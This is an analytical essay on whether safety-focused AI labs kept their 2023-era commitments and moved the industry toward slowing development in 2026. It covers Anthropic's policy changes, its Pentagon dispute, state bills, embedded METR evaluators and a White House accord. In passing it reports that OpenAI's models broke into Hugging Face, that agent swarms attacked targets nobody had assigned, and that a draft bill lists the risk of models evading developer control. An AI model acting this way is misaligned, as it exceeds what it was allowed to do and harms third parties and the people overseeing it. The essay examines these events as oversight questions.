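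Other outsiders had mixed reactions. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Chris Painter of METR told TIME that Anthropic seemed to be moving into "triage mode" because methods for measuring and reducing the risks weren't keeping up with the models' capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, welcomed the new public risk reports and judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments nobody would follow. But it also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

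Anthropic was open about what it was doing, and its argument about pausing alone is a serious one. It also admitted that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before it had built a model that required it to either stop or break its word. This was more honest than waiting for the crisis, but it means the promise was never tested when keeping it would have required a major sacrifice.

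Within nine months, Anthropic faced a situation close to one the old policy had covered. The company watches for the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had determined that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build, not those it already had. The old policy would have required matching safeguards for a model that crossed such a threshold before Anthropic could continue. The new one mainly requires the company to carry out a list of security and monitoring projects and report on them.

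### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also promised in 2023 to give up some control by gradually giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose most of the company's directors. It kept this promise before it sold shares to the public. An unsigned essay, *The Trust*, dates the change to 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

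Anthropic had dropped its promise to hold back unsafe models seven weeks earlier. The trustees couldn't have vetoed that decision themselves, because the board approves changes to the safety policy and only has to consult the Trust. Their influence comes mainly through the directors they choose.

The founders gave up some control by letting people with no financial interest appoint most of the board. But no public record shows the Trust or its directors making Anthropic do anything expensive that its managers opposed. If they dismissed Amodei, they would also face the problem that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Thousands of employees with valuable shares could threaten to leave, and the share price would probably fall within minutes. The trustees could best protect themselves by explaining in public exactly what had gone wrong, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

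### Anthropic's refusal to relax its limits on military use

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The best public evidence for this is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

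Around September 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop these limits and allow "all lawful uses" (The Washington Times, 2026). Anthropic refused. In February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a ban on Anthropic's products, and the government declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

The $200 million contract was a small loss, little more than a day's revenue at the rate Anthropic was earning in the third quarter of 2026. The label was a much bigger threat, because many of the largest companies in America are defence contractors, and some might have stopped using Claude altogether. Anthropic couldn't have known in February how far the government would go. It also gained from refusing, since Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days, but it could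 hardly have counted on that when it made its decision.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her ruling left the department free to change suppliers lawfully. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid its use in defence work. Anthropic has kept to its limits for more than nine months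 and still faces penalties for doing so.

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Altman said the agreement respected the same two principles, but critics objected that it relied too heavily on existing law. He later admitted the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI negotiated stronger wording on surveillance. xAI had reportedly already agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose.

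The refusal therefore didn't deprive the Pentagon of advanced AI, and may have done little to change how it uses the technology. But the refusal made the two limits famous, and OpenAI evidently felt it had to say that it shared them. The episode is modest evidence both for a race to the top and for the worry that a less strict competitor will take a careful lab's place.

### What held the promises in place

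Outside legal authority protected the nonprofit's control of OpenAI better than anything inside the company did. In 2023 the board's decision to fire Sam Altman lasted less than a week. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had no shares or jobs at the company to lose, helped stop it from removing the nonprofit board's control altogether. But they let OpenAI abolish the cap on profits that was part of the original bargain, and they would have had no say over a lab that made the same promises without a charity at its centre.

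Concern for their reputations helped hold labs to their promises when people could easily see whether they had kept them. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI could take back shares from former employees who refused to sign its restrictive exit agreement. Within days, OpenAI promised to release people from those agreements. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. The companies gave up very little by making these changes. Anthropic gave up much more by keeping its military limits, but those limits were also clear enough for a journalist to explain in a sentence, and many of its staff would have been angry if it had dropped them. By contrast, OpenAI could miss its target for alignment computing without outsiders being able to measure the shortfall.

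Labs have also done well with goals that help the business. Anthropic aimed to find ways around its own biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It met the target in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The work is useful, but it also improves the product and doesn't delay anything. Labs have been much less reliable when keeping a promise would have meant raising less money, using fewer chips on products or letting a competitor get ahead. Even the military refusal didn't require Anthropic to build weaker models or build them more slowly.

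Anthropic's latest decision may become the first real exception. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic went public, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's filing that it wouldn't slow down alone. The pause resembles what Anthropic promised in 2023, but it covers only general release, so the company can still train new models and use them internally. The terms Anthropic adopted in February would also allow it to resume releases if a careless rival caught up.

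## Whether safety-branded labs have led to restraint across the industry

Anthropic's pause on new releases binds only Anthropic. If its rivals use the time to catch up, dangerous AI could arrive almost as soon as it would have without the pause. To reduce total risk by a large amount, every leading developer would have to show restraint, through either a law or an agreement among rivals. If the wedge argument is right, labs that paid some attention to safety early should help bring about that restraint as the danger gets closer. Their lobbying and their conduct in 2025 and 2026 are the best test of this prediction so far.

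### What the labs wanted from state laws

The first big fight was over California's SB 1047. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo annual outside audits, and be able to shut them down promptly. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, changed it. Anthropic mainly wanted California to punish companies after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred. Wiener made many of the changes, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

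OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta opposed it too. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported it more plainly than the head of any safety-branded lab did. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign it, some of them against their employer's position. Newsom vetoed it that September.

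Those employees acted as people inside a lab are supposed to under the wedge argument, and they lost. Two of the three safety-branded labs opposed them, and the third gave lukewarm support.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required less. In July 2025, he described it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. Trade groups that include Google and Meta lobbied against the bill, though Meta called it a positive step after it became law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed, including by removing a requirement for outside audits.

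New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. None of the four companies had endorsed it. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that it might impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical infractions, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's sponsors replied that it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Mikhail Samin and other critics accused Clark of misdescribing the bill.

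Clark argued that some of the bill's key definitions were too broad or unclear for a company to know how to comply, and said Anthropic was giving feedback without taking a position. The complaint about the drafting was reasonable, and large fines were possible. But it didn't answer the critics' point about smaller companies, which was correct, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have corrected the remark publicly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after cutting the maximum fines and bringing the text closer to California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI then welcomed it.

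Illinois has since followed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Moses points out that California's law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. So the laws that safety-branded labs have supported make it easier to see what developers are doing, but don't slow them down.

### Money, Congress and the leaked bill

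Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying in 2024, Alphabet roughly $15 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. These totals cover every subject the companies lobby on, so they reveal little about the companies' positions on safety. Election spending reveals more. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. Meta set up political funds of its own. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which is on the opposing side. Anthropic and OpenAI's president are therefore backing opposing campaigns, although both companies were founded out of fear of what AI could do.

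The biggest dispute in Congress is over preemption, or whether federal law should stop states from making their own AI rules. In early 2025 OpenAI and Google both asked the Trump administration for federal rules that would override state ones. Republicans then proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal law to replace them. Lobbyists for Google and Meta reportedly urged the Senate to pass it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, criticized the ban in The New York Times, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Anthropic's opposition can't have decided such a lopsided vote, but the company did oppose a ban that would have spared it from complying with state AI laws.

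A proposal for federal law to override state AI laws returned in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. One safety group said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The next week, Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

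On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, which made clearer what the company meant by "rigorous". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It couldn't block a model expected to cause $800 million of damage and injure 40 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

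In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the Obernolte and Trahan bill, and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft put proposals the company had published months earlier into legal language. He said it left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a company is asking for whatever text it circulates, and that this text becomes the starting point for any compromise.

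Anthropic soon said it would revise the bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes safety advocates as "viscerally angry". Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should set minimum requirements that states are free to exceed in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with him on both points.

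This is the clearest case in 2026 of critics using a lab's safety claims to change its behavior. People who had taken Anthropic's claims seriously used them to shame the company into asking for more. A company that had never made such claims would have been much harder to shame. But the critics could only do this because somebody leaked the draft, and in private Anthropic had been asking for less than its reputation suggested.

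### The summer's calls for a way to slow down

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI was approaching recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. It cited nuclear arms treaties as a loose model and said all the leading labs would have to take part and show that they had slowed. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

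The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 and lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever among the signatories.

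The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the aim, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter had ten times as many names as the 2024 letter about SB 1047, but it took less courage to sign, because Amodei signed it too, whereas some of the employees who signed in 2024 were contradicting their bosses.

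Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the slowdown should start now. His first reason was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His second was that in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time for alignment.

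Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed the call, although these competitors have spent years accusing one another of recklessness. But the only part of the plan Amodei offered to carry out alone was letting outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. The slowdown depended on the other companies and on governments.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days later, President Trump signed an agreement on AI safety with the heads or senior executives of Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Its title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, make sure they don't hack into other systems, and have an internal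 team check that this monitoring works. Each also promised to hire an outside auditor or evaluator and have an independent board committee receive all the reports.

These would be useful habits, and Meta and xAI were further from adopting them than the others. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it only "morally binding". A week-long visit by an evaluator could satisfy its terms, whereas Amodei had proposed giving evaluators continuous access like an employee's. The commitments also don't limit how fast a company may improve its models.

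Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei told reporters it was "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, OpenAI announced products to make AI agents more independent. The New York Times also reported that day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their staff months before the break-ins began. If that report is right, OpenAI had people inside who saw the danger coming, as supporters of the wedge argument hope for, but their warnings didn't prevent the break-ins.

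### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic began to keep its September promise within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving METR employee-like access and also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

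The evaluators published their first results on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR was willing to disagree with its host in public, saying that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for such acceleration, but it isn't clear that METR's view had anything to do with it.

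Readers mostly can't check METR's reasoning, however. Anthropic can remove non-public information from METR's reports, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason if Anthropic is sincerely worried about racing, but it would be convenient even if Anthropic weren't. METR did have the right to say that it had left information out and whether the omissions mattered.

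Dave Karpf's doubts about evaluators who hope for jobs at the lab apply to METR, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) raises others. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few people, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Gyges concludes that METR can't check Anthropic at all. I think that goes too far, because an evaluator with no power to stop a project can still tell the public that a lab's account of it is wrong. But METR could hardly make Anthropic slow down against its will.

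### The proposals of November

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to control the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still called stopping or pausing the development of AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

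These powers are far stronger than those in Anthropic's October draft. In 2024 the company did not want California to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred, but now its chief executive was asking for government to have the power to stop a training run.

Altman and Brockman published their proposal for agreed limits on AI's abilities on the same day. According to The Next Web, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is roughly how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A lower perplexity indicates a more capable model.

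Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A lab at the limit could also use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of text. Kaplan's objection seems right, and it suggests that the labs are still far from a limit they could agree to. Still, two of the industry's fiercest competitors were publicly debating how to measure a speed limit, which would have been hard to imagine a year earlier.

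### Whether any lab has slowed down

Most developments in 2026 were statements or promises. The table separates these from what the labs have done.

| Step | Kind | Effect on the pace of development so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June call for a way to pause | Words | None |
| The employees' letter | Words | None |
| Amodei's call to slow down | Words | None by itself |
| White House accord | Promise nobody can enforce | None, since it sets no speed limit |
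| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Act | None directly, but they could verify a slowdown |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Words | None |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps with capabilities research | Promise, described as experimental | Two weeks at most for each such model |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Act | Delays products, but not training |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model's training | Act | At least six weeks at one company |

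Anthropic's training delay is the best evidence that any lab has slowed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment work. Dario Amodei, the CEO, said no security incident had forced the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

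The six-week delay is substantial for Anthropic, but its effect on total risk is probably small. In the earlier worked example, each month of delay reduced risk by 0.3 percentage points. Six weeks would then reduce it by about 0.4 points, but only if the first really dangerous system also arrived six weeks later and no rival built one sooner. Outsiders also don't know the original schedule, or whether Anthropic used the spare chips to speed up other research. METR's staff could find out, which would be a good use of their access.

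Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is at most a quarter of the one Amodei wants the law to require. The difference shows how much longer a lab is willing to wait if every other lab has to do the same. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2, the top-ranked public model, between the two essays.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have announced no comparable delay to training. According to Basu, Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which might protect those decisions from impatient shareholders. But OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the time, and labs usually spend money on that scale on more computing power. So there is no sign yet that one lab's slight slowdown, which lasted a few weeks, has slowed the others.

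### Who made the calls count

Supporters of the labs can argue that the progress of 2026 would have been impossible without safety-minded people at the leading labs. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute collected thousands of signatures for a six-month pause, but no lab paused. In 2026 the heads of the labs were among those asking for restraint, and the White House responded within weeks. The lab heads also had information that outsiders couldn't get on their own. Amodei's main reason for slowing down was how much AI was speeding up research inside the labs, and METR could assess this only because Anthropic gave it access.

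Anthropic's disclosures had already influenced the government once. In April, the company revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios credits this with pushing the Trump administration, which had wanted as little regulation as possible, into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. A company less interested in safety might have released the model and left the public to discover these capabilities.

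Critics reply that the labs are warning about dangers they helped create. Anthropic built Mythos, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and both companies use AI to speed up the research that Amodei now wants to limit. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that some thought training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Staff speaking to reporters is the kind of pressure expected under the wedge argument. Anthropic announced its pause six days after the Axios report, but the companies had already built the models that frightened them.

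The critics can also point out that Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight. The safety researchers Scott Alexander spoke to in 2023 thought they already had plenty to study. A pause then would also have come when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, whereas it is now ahead. That doesn't make Amodei wrong. But if he is right, a month of preparation is worth much more today than it was in 2023, so the acceleration Anthropic causes by leading the field does more harm now than it would have done then.

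According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The charge is strongest against audits and risk assessments, which Anthropic already pays for and a newcomer would find expensive. It is weaker against the speed limit. If only a model that advances the frontier triggers the wait, the leader loses 60 to 90 days each time, and a rival three months behind can nearly catch up. If every large model triggers it, the leaders keep their places. Legislators would have to choose between these versions, and which one Anthropic lobbies for could help show whether the charge is fair.

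I think the supporters are right that the labs' warnings carried unusual weight, and the critics are right that events led to much of the restraint. OpenAI's break-in gave Amodei one of his two reasons. Without safety-branded labs, some company would probably still have had a similar accident, perhaps years later, but it might have had fewer people inside ready to explain what the accident meant.

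### Pressure that uses the labs' own words

People who want to stop the labs can also use the labs' warnings against them. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

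A private plaintiff under those laws normally has to show that it has lost money or property, which is hard to do when the harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Even if the suit fails, it may lead companies to say less, because it uses a chief executive's frank statements as evidence and so gives lawyers at every lab a reason to recommend silence. If leaders took that advice and stopped giving warnings that go against their own interests, outsiders would lose some of their best information.

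Legislators can also draw on the same statements without punishing anyone for making them. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, Newsom told California's agencies to develop recommendations on embedded auditors, mandatory independent checks and kill switches, according to Moses. On 7 December state legislators introduced several bills, including one for an outright moratorium. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines another, SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power that labs can use for AI research, require them to spend a minimum on safety, and make them wait before using a new model to develop the next. It could also let the government cap how fast capabilities grow. Mowshowitz writes that a year earlier such a bill would have been well outside what politicians could seriously discuss.

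Unlike the accord, SB 27 would bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike, and it includes a version of the waiting period that Amodei wants from Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Trump could still veto a federal law, so California's bill may be the labs' first real chance to accept a limit on their speed. Amodei has said that states should be free to go further than Washington, and Anthropic's lobbyists will now have to decide whether to support California's attempt to do so.
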